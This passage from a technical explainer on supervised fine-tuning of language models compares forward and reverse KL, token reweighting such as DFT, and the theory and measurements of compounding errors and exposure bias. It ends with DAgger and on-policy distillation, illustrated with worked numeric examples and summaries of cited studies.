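A model that can represent its demonstrator exactly brings both KL divergences to zero. The two divergences differ when the model is misspecified and can only copy the demonstrator imperfectly.

Suppose a demonstrator almost always answers a prompt with response A or B, and only rarely with C. A developer has to choose between two models that imitate the demonstrator imperfectly.

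| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Narrow student | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student. The narrow student almost never gives response B, which the demonstrator gives about half the time, and that response alone adds 0.49 · log(0.49/0.01), or about 1.91, to its forward KL. The broad student gives C twenty times as often as the demonstrator does, but forward KL weights that mismatch by only 0.02, the demonstrator's probability of giving C.

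Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student because it weights each response by how often the student gives it. The broad student's excess of C contributes 0.40 · log(0.40/0.02), or about 1.20. The narrow student rarely gives B, so B adds almost nothing to its total.

Researchers call the first tendency mass-covering, because the model spreads its probability over everything the demonstrator does, and the second mode-seeking, because the model concentrates on one of the demonstrator's common responses (a mode). Which is better depends on the responses. If A and B are two good explanations and C is dangerous advice, the broad student is much worse, although the SFT loss ranks it first. If A and B are two legitimate answers to a contested political question, the narrow student favours one side. The example also shows how SFT can produce responses that hardly any demonstrator would write. A model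 with limited capacity that is trained to cover every demonstrated response may also give probability to responses that fall between them.

### Why SFT uses forward KL

To compute forward KL up to a constant, a developer needs samples from the demonstrator and probabilities from the model, and has both. Reverse KL requires the opposite:

KL(π ‖ π_D) = average over the model's responses of [ log π(y | x) − log π_D(y | x) ]

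The last term is the probability that the demonstrator would have written the model's response. A file of demonstrations does not contain this probability, and it can't be usefully estimated by counting how often the response appears in the file. A new response of 100 tokens will almost certainly not appear there, whether it is excellent or terrible, so the estimate would be zero and the divergence infinite in either case. Developers can get around this by training a discriminator to tell the model's responses from the demonstrator's, or by using as the demonstrator a language model whose probabilities can be computed.

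Both divergences belong to a larger family, the f-divergences:

D_f(P ‖ Q) = Σ Q(y) · f( P(y) / Q(y) )

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. With the demonstrator as P and the model as Q, f(u) = u log u gives forward KL and f(u) = −log u gives reverse KL. Another member, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

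The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, so it stays finite even when only the demonstrator or only the student would give a particular response. In the example above it is about 0.13 for the broad student and 0.19 for the narrow one, so it favours the broad student, as forward KL does. Computing it also requires the demonstrator's probabilities, because the midpoint includes them. Sun matches members of the family to established methods of adversarial imitation, all of which need a discriminator. Among these objectives, only forward KL reduces to ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of demonstrations.

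### Closed and open tasks

Sun infers from the mass-covering tendency that SFT suits closed tasks, where few responses are acceptable, better than open ones, where many are. When nearly all the demonstrator's responses are of one kind, a model that covers them all also concentrates on that kind. When the responses vary widely, a limited model trained to cover them all will also produce poor responses in between. The inference is plausible if the aim is for each response to be good, but someone who wants variety, for example in fiction or brainstorming, might prefer mass-covering on open tasks.

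Sun and van der Schaar later ran SFT on two tasks built from Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored the results with "golden" reward models, which are publicly available and were not used in the training.

On the Harmless task, the fine-tuned model scored 1.785, higher than the 1.704 scored by its demonstrator, GPT-4. On the Helpful task, it scored below GPT-4. Sun and van der Schaar attribute the difference to the variety of acceptable responses, which is limited on the Harmless task and greater on the Helpful task.

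However, almost everything else differed too.

| | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | GPT-2 | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
| Training prompts | 42,500 | 43,800 |
| Demonstrations obtained | 25,600 | 42,700 |
| Maximum response length | 48 tokens | 128 tokens |
| Judge | A reward model for harmlessness | A different, general reward model |

The missing demonstrations are a particular problem because GPT-4's content filter blocked about 40% of the Harmless prompts, presumably the worst ones, but very few of the Helpful prompts. The filter also blocked some test prompts, which makes GPT-4's own score harder to interpret. The lead of 0.08 is small, since the margins that Sun and van der Schaar give for their best-of-n scores on the same task range from about 0.04 to 0.13. And it is easier to match GPT-4 at saying something harmless in 48 tokens than at being useful in 128,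 regardless of how many good responses each task allows.

Average reward is also the wrong measure for this hypothesis. Mass-covering should produce a small share of bad responses, or more variety among the good ones. An average can hide the bad responses, and a judge that scores one response at a time cannot reward variety. For now, the results are compatible with Sun's claim but give it little support. A researcher could test it by training the same model on tasks that differ only in how many responses are acceptable, and comparing SFT with a mode-seeking method on each.

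The experiments are more informative about the choice of demonstrator. Sun and van der Schaar also applied SFT to the preferred responses in the original preference dataset, using the same loss as in their main experiment but without GPT-4's text, and found a negligible improvement. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on the demonstrations, with each one treated as the winner against a response from the untrained model, did better on both tasks than DPO on the human preference data. Since GPT-4 wrote only the demonstrations, this comparison can't show whether the difference comes from the type of data or the quality of the writer.

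### Giving less weight to surprising tokens

Several recent methods keep the demonstrations but change how much each token counts. The best known is dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, introduced after comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. They rewrote the SFT gradient, for a prompt x with demonstrated response y*, as an average over responses drawn from the model:

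∇L = −average over the model's responses y of [ (1 / π(y | x)) · 1(y = y*) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here 1(y = y*) equals 1 if the model reproduces the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. It plays the part of a reward. The unusual element is the factor 1/π(y | x), which becomes enormous when the model finds the demonstration unlikely. Wu and colleagues argue that this factor makes training unstable and encourages the model to overfit rare tokens. Their remedy is to multiply each token's loss by the token's own probability, treated as a constant when computing the gradient:

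L_DFT = average of Σₜ −[π(aₜ | sₜ)]_constant · log π(aₜ | sₜ)

A logit is the raw score that a network gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. If a demonstrated token has probability p, one SFT update raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p, while one DFT update raises it in proportion to p(1 − p).

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
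| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

SFT gives the most weight to tokens the model did not expect, while DFT gives them little. The table also suggests that the instability argument is overstated. The rewritten gradient is correct, but SFT never samples responses from the model. The factor 1/π only compensates for how rarely the model would have produced the demonstration, so the push on the logit never exceeds 1.

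Another result further weakens the theoretical argument. The derivation calls for weighting each demonstration by the probability of the whole response, but when Wu and colleagues tried this, average accuracy on mathematics was 15.75%, no better than the untrained model's 15.92%. They attribute this to the weights being too small. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a joint probability of less than one in a billion, so hardly any loss remains. The version that works applies the weights token by token, which the derivation justifies only loosely.

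DFT also has a different objective. Wu and colleagues show that its gradient is that of the token's probability rather than its logarithm. In the example with three responses, treating each as a single token, DFT therefore maximises 0.49 · π(A) + 0.49 · π(B) + 0.02 · π(C). An exact copy of the demonstrator scores 0.4806, as does the narrow student. Any student that never gives C scores 0.49, even if it always answers A. DFT is thus a kind of mode-seeking that requires only demonstrations. It no longer matches the demonstrator, because the student that maximises its objective chooses the demonstrator's most common token at every state.

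Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematical problems and tested them on five benchmarks. These are the average accuracies, in percent.

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
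| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

DFT also beat SFT on average in code generation tests. Better demonstrations helped about as much as the new loss. When the smaller Qwen model was trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, SFT reached 29.16% and DFT reached 38.19%. Importance-weighted SFT, a competing method that computes its weights with a separate reference model, did worse than DFT on four of the five models and better on the largest Qwen model.

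Part of the gain may come from sharper distributions rather than better reasoning. The researchers generated every answer at temperature 1, which samples tokens at exactly the probabilities the model assigns. At this temperature, a model that concentrates probability on its most likely tokens makes fewer random slips in a long calculation. Lowering the temperature can give an SFT model a similar benefit without further training.

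One of their experiments fits this explanation. They had the smaller Qwen model answer the training questions and kept the roughly 140,000 correct solutions. Plain SFT on these raised its accuracy to 23.97%, while DFT on the same solutions raised it to 35.43%. Because the model had written the solutions itself, there was little new to imitate apart from the effect of the filtering, and we would expect a loss that sharpens the model's existing output distribution to help. After DFT, the model's probabilities for the training tokens also moved towards the extremes. The least likely tokens were generally connecting words and punctuation.

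DFT did worse than SFT when the demonstrations contained facts the model did not know. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. A new fact appears in a demonstration as a token the model did not expect, and DFT ignores such tokens. In effect, DFT assumes that surprising tokens are noise, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on robots that learn from imperfect demonstrators for the same idea.

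Later studies qualify these results without overturning them. In a controlled test on synthetic data, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DFT does better than SFT when there are too few examples for their difficulty. As the data grow, DFT levels off sooner and SFT eventually overtakes it. The study also cites earlier evidence that DFT's gains depend on context. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) found that training data with high reward scores made small models worse at mathematics under both SFT and DFT. This suggests that the data were mainly responsible and that reweighting tokens does not repair a poor match between demonstrator and learner.

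Other researchers have built on DFT. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that DFT optimises a closer approximation to the reinforcement learning objective than SFT does, provided the model assigns some demonstrations a higher probability than others. *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises DFT for treating every demonstration as equally suitable, and adds a weight to each whole demonstration based on how well it fits the current model. *GFT* (2026) replaces the single demonstration with a group of responses to compare, and limits extreme weights. Its experiments cover only mathematics, with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

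Most of this evidence concerns tasks with checkable answers, whereas alignment often requires a model to produce responses to which it currently assigns low probability. Suppose a pretrained model gives a probability of 0.01 to the first word of a polite refusal. By the figures above, each DFT update would push that word's logit a hundred times less than an SFT update would. A reweighted loss could therefore improve a model's performance on mathematics while making it slow to learn to refuse.

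## Whether small errors compound over a long response

SFT trains a model on text that the demonstrator wrote, but a model answering a user continues its own text. A common argument holds that this difference makes long responses fail. At every token the model has some probability of making an error, and an error produces a context that the demonstrations do not contain. Because the model was not trained on such contexts, it is more likely to err again and cannot return to familiar text. A long enough response will therefore almost certainly go wrong. The usual illustration is a self-driving car that drifts towards the edge of the road. Its training data came from drivers who stayed in the middle of the lane, so it never learned to steer back.

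Researchers in imitation learning call the difference between the two sets of contexts "distribution shift". Language researchers call it "exposure bias", because training exposes the model only to the demonstrator's text.

### A one percent error rate

If a model errs with probability ε at each token, and errors are independent, the probability that n tokens contain no error is (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, about 37% of 100-token responses are free of errors, but only 0.7% of 500-token responses are. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) traces this calculation to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. According to the paper, the calculation assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the whole task.

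Even under these assumptions, the formula sets no fixed limit on length, and a small gain in accuracy can multiply the length of task that a model completes. A model with per-step accuracy p has probability s of completing a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%.

The formula also treats every token as equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose separate error rates for k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and for the rest, which grammar and nearby text largely determine:

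P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. If only these key tokens can go wrong, and each does so 1% of the time, a 500-token response has 45 key tokens and a 64% chance of being correct. This calculation drops the assumption of a uniform error rate, but the chance of a correct response still falls exponentially with length. With the same share of key tokens, a 5,000-token response has a 1% chance of being correct. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this conclusion by hypothesizing that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the response, or stops growing. Nobody has measured the number of key tokens and the error rates for key and other tokens together on one benchmark.

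### The classical bounds

Imitation learning theory replaces "correct" with reward. Let H be the horizon, R the largest total reward a trajectory can earn, and ε the average rate at which the model's action differs from the demonstrator's in the demonstrator's own states. The probability that the model departs from the demonstrator at some point is at most Hε. After a departure it may lose everything, so its shortfall (the demonstrator's expected reward minus the model's) is at most about

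R · H · ε

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the shortfall can be this large even in a problem with three states. If each step earns up to one point, R equals H and the bound becomes H²ε. With 500 steps and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 25 points out of 500. If each error lost only the point for its own step, the shortfall would be 0.05 points.

The error rate ε depends on the amount of data. Suppose that training chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the demonstrator's, and judges them by 0-1 loss, which counts the actions that differ from the demonstrator's. With n demonstrations, ε is then of order log|Π|/n, and the shortfall is of order

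R · H · log|Π| / n

Online imitation, in which the demonstrator also gives the correct action in states that the learner reached by itself, improves this to

μ · H · log|Π| / n

The recoverability parameter μ is the most that one wrong action can lower the score if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the model has written "The color of the sky is green", the demonstrator could add "sorry, blue". A lenient judge would barely penalise the response, so μ would be small. If an automatic checker scores only the first color in the answer, no correction can raise the score, and μ equals R. Online imitation then has no advantage in these bounds.

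The quadratic growth comes from tasks that give a reward at every step. A response usually gets one score for the whole text, so we can set R to 1 regardless of length, and the classical bound for SFT becomes linear in H. Linear growth would still be a serious problem, since a response ten times as long would need ten times as many demonstrations.

### How the log loss removes the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a better bound for the log loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given state, and Π contains the demonstrator's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ

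shortfall ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon H no longer appears directly, but it can still enter through |Π|. If a separate policy governs each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H. Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, use the same parameters at every position, so |Π| need not grow with response length.

The proof measures the difference between two distributions over whole trajectories by the squared Hellinger distance,

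D²(P, Q) = Σ ( √P(y) − √Q(y) )²

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. The SFT loss on a response is −log of the probability of the whole response, so SFT is maximum likelihood estimation with whole responses as the data points. A standard result then gives D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. Length does not matter here because n counts responses rather than tokens.

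This distance limits how much reward the model can lose relative to a deterministic demonstrator. Such a demonstrator gives a prompt exactly one response, which the model reproduces with some probability q. The model can lose reward only when it writes something else, so its shortfall is at most R(1 − q). The squared Hellinger distance D² between the model and the demonstrator is 2(1 − √q), which is never smaller than 1 − q. The shortfall is therefore at most R · D².

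The general proof also covers environments with random transitions, but with a larger constant. It uses the probability that the two policies disagree at least once along a trajectory. This probability is the same whether the learner or the demonstrator chooses the actions, because the two trajectories are identical until the first disagreement. Foster and colleagues can therefore move from the demonstrator's states to the learner's without adding a factor of H.

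This proof treats any departure from the demonstration as a total loss, so it doesn't assume that the model recovers from errors. It drops the assumption that the per-token error rate stays the same as responses get longer. An average error rate of one in a thousand tokens could mean that one response in a thousand is wrong from beginning to end and the rest are fine, or that errors are scattered, so that about 39% of 500-token responses contain one. Scattered errors are easy to detect, because a few demonstrations are enough to include a token that the model gets wrong, and training then corrects it. The classical argument calculates the damage from scattered errors using an error rate that comes from the concentrated case.

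Log loss explains only part of this result. Foster and colleagues also show that 0-1 loss achieves the same rate if every policy in Π is deterministic and training finds one that fits the data perfectly. When training misses the minimum loss by ε_opt, the shortfall can grow by RHε_opt under 0-1 loss, compared with about Rε_opt under log loss. But ε_opt is an average over steps for 0-1 loss and a sum over steps for log loss, so if every token adds a fixed amount of error, the log-loss bound also grows with length.

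For some sets of policies, online imitation provably cannot improve on SFT. When tasks give a reward at every step, any method has a shortfall of order H/n on some problems, even if errors are easy to recover from. In theory, online feedback does help if each step has its own policy, but developers seldom build models that way.

### Limits of the theorem

People do not always answer the same prompt in the same words, so the deterministic case is a poor description of most demonstrations. For a demonstrator who varies, the bound becomes, up to constants,

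√( σ² log|Π| / n ) + R log(n) · log|Π| / n

where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's own choices affect the reward. It is never larger than R², so with one score per response there is still no explicit dependence on length. But the first term shrinks more slowly, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. A demonstrator whose alternatives are all equally good has σ² = 0 and avoids this cost. In tasks that pay at every step, a variable demonstrator can make the required number of demonstrations grow with H² again, and online feedback does not prevent this either.

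In practice, the bounds are weak because Π is so large. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 89 billion. With InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations, the deterministic bound would exceed 50 million, although the shortfall cannot exceed 1. Tighter complexity measures exist for simple policies, but Foster and colleagues leave open which measure is right for general policies. Their result helps explain how the shortfall changes with length but gives little information about its size in a real model.

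Realizability, the assumption that some policy in Π matches the demonstrator exactly, is even stronger. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs problems where it fails. In these problems, the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε² from the demonstrator, while the model that minimises the log loss has a distance of order ε²H. If the best model's squared distance is 0.001 and responses have 500 tokens, SFT may produce a model with a squared distance near 0.5. Errors therefore compound again, and more demonstrations cannot fix this.

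Changing the loss does not help much. Rohatgi and colleagues show that any objective that sums a loss over tokens, including those used in online imitation, can amplify error by a factor of order H, the response length, in the worst case. A statistical method that compares whole distributions avoids this factor, but it requires solving a minimax problem, which is impractical at scale. For a simplified class of language models, they also prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can remove the dependence on length.

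These are worst cases, and the conclusion depends on how the mismatch is measured. Foster and colleagues still obtain a horizon-free bound when the mismatch is small in χ²-divergence, a stricter measure that becomes infinite if the demonstrator sometimes writes a response to which the model assigns zero probability. A small model that learns from a much larger one is an obvious candidate for a large mismatch by this measure. Misspecification also gives online feedback an advantage unrelated to length, which the next section covers.

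### Experiments with a demonstrator the model can copy

Foster and colleagues tested the theory in four environments. In each, the demonstrator was a neural network. The learner started from new random parameters but had the same architecture, which guarantees realizability. They scaled rewards so that the demonstrator earned at most 1 on average, whatever the horizon.

The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game Beamrider, where the player shoots enemies. In Walker2d the shortfall hardly changed. In Beamrider it got slightly smaller with longer horizons, perhaps because a longer demonstration contains more examples of the same skill. In a driving game with obstacles, the shortfall rose slightly with the horizon.

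The language experiment gave the least favourable result. A small transformer received an unfinished string of brackets, such as "([", and had to close them in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the shortfall grew with the number of symbols the model had to write. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task rather than to compounding, since a longer string of brackets needs a more complex policy. As evidence, they report that a measure based on the size of the demonstrator's weights rose with the horizon, much more for brackets than for the driving game. This explanation is consistent with the theorem, but the measure is only a rough stand-in for complexity, and many real writing tasks also get harder as they get longer.

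Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test on language models. They improved a model with reinforcement learning, then had it write demonstrations for the original. Because the two models share an architecture, the learner can represent the demonstrator exactly. On Countdown, GSM8K and a set of harder math problems, SFT matched the demonstrator's accuracy. On-policy distillation, which trains on the learner's own outputs, was neither more accurate nor faster to train. If errors compounded badly under SFT, distillation should have had an advantage. This was an easy case, though, because the demonstrator differed from the learner only by some reinforcement learning.

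### Measurements of exposure bias

Researchers tried to fix exposure bias in language models before they had measured it. In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which replaces some tokens of the demonstration with the model's own predictions, increasingly often as training goes on. This gives the model practice in contexts that include its own output, but the targets still come from the original text. If the demonstration is "The color of the sky is blue" and the model's second token is "sky", the next target is still "of", so training raises the probability of "The sky of". A correct target would have to come from someone who has read what the model wrote.

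He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested directly whether errors accumulate in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue openings from real articles and openings the model had written. If errors accumulate, the model should do worse after its own openings, and the gap should widen as the openings get longer. Real openings improved automatic measures of quality by about 1% at most, and the gap did not grow between 20 and 60 tokens. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave continuations of 60-token openings 3.61 for quality when the opening was real and 3.59 when the model had written it. The difference in consistency with the opening was somewhat larger, at 3.93 against 3.80, but it did not clearly grow with length either.

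When He and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens in a real opening with random ones, quality fell by about 10%. But as the model continued writing after a scrambled opening, its text improved, an effect they call self-recovery. This contradicts the premise that a model cannot return to good text after an error, at least when the text only has to read well. A model that gets a date wrong can still write a fluent paragraph, and the automatic measures and quality ratings might not reflect the mistake.

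Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They had the small GPT-2 model continue Wikipedia passages up to 512 tokens, and used a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia as the demonstrator. At each token of the generated text, they measured how far the model's prediction was from the demonstrator's. They added up these differences and compared the total with what it would have been if the model had made errors at the same rate as it does when given real text as context. They attributed the excess to exposure bias.

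| Way of choosing tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token (greedy) | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, which tracks five candidate texts | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of total error as near-quadratic, in line with the classical theory. This description fits the shape of the curve but suggests more error than they measured. The classical worst case for 512 tokens is 512 times the error without accumulation, while the measured totals were 1.25 to 1.7 times that error. The largest increases came from greedy decoding and beam search, which do not follow the probabilities that the model learned. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 kept repeating the same sentence about a blockade. Sampling at temperature 1, which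 is the policy that SFT trains and the theorems describe, produced a total 39% above the error without accumulation.

The results support the premise that models make more errors in contexts they generated themselves, but they do not show the runaway failure that the simple argument predicts. Developers who monitor training by the loss on held-out text may also miss these errors, because in this experiment that loss correlated almost perfectly with the average error per token in real contexts (0.9997) but only weakly with the error per token in generated ones (0.40). In Walker2d, by contrast, Foster and colleagues found that held-out log loss predicted reward well.

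### Errors in long tasks

A single small error can make a calculation wrong, even though text can contain many and still read fluently. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that is difficult only because it is long. The model receives a list of words with a number for each. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models they tested did the first step almost perfectly. Yet without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, had made an error in more than half its runs by the fifteenth turn. *LEAD* (2026) describes the same pattern in algorithmic puzzles, where accuracy falls quickly as the number of steps grows, although each step is simple.

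The error rate also rose during the task. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When they corrected every past answer, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the context was not the main problem for those models. When they inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models were no less susceptible. This is good evidence that earlier errors make later ones more likely, contrary to the simple formula's assumption that errors are independent.

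Sinha and colleagues suggest that models make further mistakes because they continue their context in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes most likely continues with another. If so, the model is imitating the pattern in its context, as it learned to do in pretraining, rather than failing because the context is unfamiliar, as the classical argument holds.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this weakness, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Written reasoning also let models carry out more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 completed no more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 9,800 steps.

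With reasoning, therefore, past errors no longer make new ones more likely, at least on this task. This does not settle whether errors compound under imitation learning, because Qwen3's developers trained these models with reinforcement learning. Sinha and colleagues think such training may direct a model towards success rather than merely continuing its context. They also offer the simpler explanation that the models drop their earlier reasoning from the context and work out each turn afresh. Removing the history also helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

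*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a related result for models that predict how a situation described in text will develop. Researchers inserted a false fact into the predicted state. Its influence persisted when each prediction became the input to the next, but faded when the model reasoned to the later state without feeding predictions back in.

The number of tokens may be the wrong measure of length. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) re-examines five papers often cited as evidence that reliability falls steeply with length. One of them, BABILong, tests models on questions about facts hidden in long documents. Most models did well up to 4,000 tokens when a question depended on a single fact, but questions that combined several facts were harder. By this account, a long response is much riskier if it contains many steps that depend on one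 another.

Neither a constant nor a steadily rising error rate would predict how long-running agents often fail. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up. Averaging over runs would make performance appear to decay gradually, although most runs show no decay.

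Developers can also include errors and recoveries in the demonstrations, as Motif 3's developers did by adding corrected continuations. An SFT model trained on such data has examples of what to do after a mistake, as long as its own mistakes resemble those in the data.

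## Asking the demonstrator about the model's own outputs

A developer who writes mistakes and corrections into the demonstrations has to guess which mistakes the model will make. Online imitation removes the need to guess, because the demonstrator responds to the model's own outputs. Its advocates usually argue that it stops errors from compounding. Recent work on language models suggests another benefit, which appears even when a response counts as a single decision. The model may be unable to produce some of the demonstrator's answers, and feedback on its own attempts can direct it towards answers it can produce.

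### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed the standard procedure, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). It runs in rounds:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and a program records each state and action.
2. The learner trains on these pairs, as in behaviour cloning.
3. The learner performs the task, and the program records the states it reaches.
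4. For each of those states, the demonstrator gives the action that they would have taken.
5. The program adds the new pairs to the old ones, and the learner retrains on the whole collection.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat, and the developer keeps the version that does best on validation data.

Suppose a language model has written "The color of the sky is green". After "is", the demonstrator would give "blue" as the next token. After "green", the mistake has already happened, so the demonstrator might begin a correction such as ", sorry, blue" by giving a comma, a label that scheduled sampling cannot supply.

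The old pairs stay in the collection because a learner trained only on the latest round could return to earlier mistakes. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the learners errs in its own states at a rate close to ε_N, the error rate of the best single policy in Π over the states from all rounds. If Π contains the demonstrator's policy, ε_N can be zero. Otherwise, more rounds cannot bring the guarantee below ε_N.

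Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a person as the demonstrator, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the demonstrator. A program can label thousands of states with little effort, but a person labelling a 500-token response would have to supply 500 next tokens, most of them in the middle of a sentence the model wrote.

### On-policy distillation

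A language model can do this labelling in one pass, since it assigns a probability to every token in any text. On-policy distillation uses such a model as the demonstrator, or teacher. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training, the student. With π_T for the teacher, the usual objective is to

minimise the average over the student's responses of Σₜ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π_T(· | sₜ) )

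This sum equals the reverse KL between whole responses.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes an implementation on top of ordinary reinforcement learning code. The student samples a response, the teacher computes the log-probability of each token in it, and the program gives each token the reward

log π_T(aₜ | sₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The reward is positive when the teacher gives the sampled token a higher probability than the student does, and negative when it gives a lower one. Suppose that after "The color of the sky is" the student gives "blue" a probability of 0.5, "green" 0.3 and "grey" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.9, 0.01 and 0.09. If the student samples "green", the reward is log(0.01/0.3), or −3.40. The update changes the sampled token's logit in proportion to the reward times one minus the token's probability, and every other logit in proportion to minus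 the reward times its own token's probability.

| Sampled token | Chance | Reward | Push on "blue" | Push on "green" | Push on "grey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.5 | +0.59 | +0.29 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| green | 0.3 | −3.40 | +1.70 | −2.38 | +0.68 |
| grey | 0.2 | −0.80 | +0.40 | +0.24 | −0.64 |
| Average | | −0.89 | +0.74 | −0.75 | +0.02 |

The average push is exactly the direction that lowers reverse KL fastest. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) gives a short proof. By the product rule, the gradient of Σ π(v) log(π(v)/π_T(v)) has two parts:

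Σ ∇π(v) · log(π(v)/π_T(v)) + Σ π(v) · ∇ log π(v)

The second part is the gradient of Σ π(v). That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. A single sampled token gives a noisy estimate of the first part, as the table shows. "Grey" rises slightly on average, although the student already overuses it, because the student overuses "green" much more.

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes three versions of the update. The first computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary, and the second over only the k tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. The third uses only the sampled token; it is the most common and takes the least compute. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the second version with k = 16.

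Feedback on every token can show where a response went wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but the student treats the question as arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalise the tokens that begin this line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the preceding text. The student therefore learns to avoid the mistake, but it learns to recover from it only if the teacher would recover when continuing the same text.

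### From compressing models to post-training

On-policy distillation began as a way to compress large models into small ones. Earlier methods trained the student on a fixed set of texts. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, recognised that the teacher could serve as DAgger's demonstrator. Their method, generalized knowledge distillation, lets the user choose the fraction of training text that the student writes and the divergence used to compare the two models' token probabilities. They used T5 models of 77 to 800 million parameters as students and one of about 3 billion as the teacher. When the students wrote all the training text, the average improvement over the starting student was 2.1 times that of the older methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

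Most of these main results used forward KL, computed on the student's own outputs, so the source of the text and the direction of the divergence are separate choices. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* also argues this. The best divergence varied by task, and mode-seeking divergences often gave better but less varied output.

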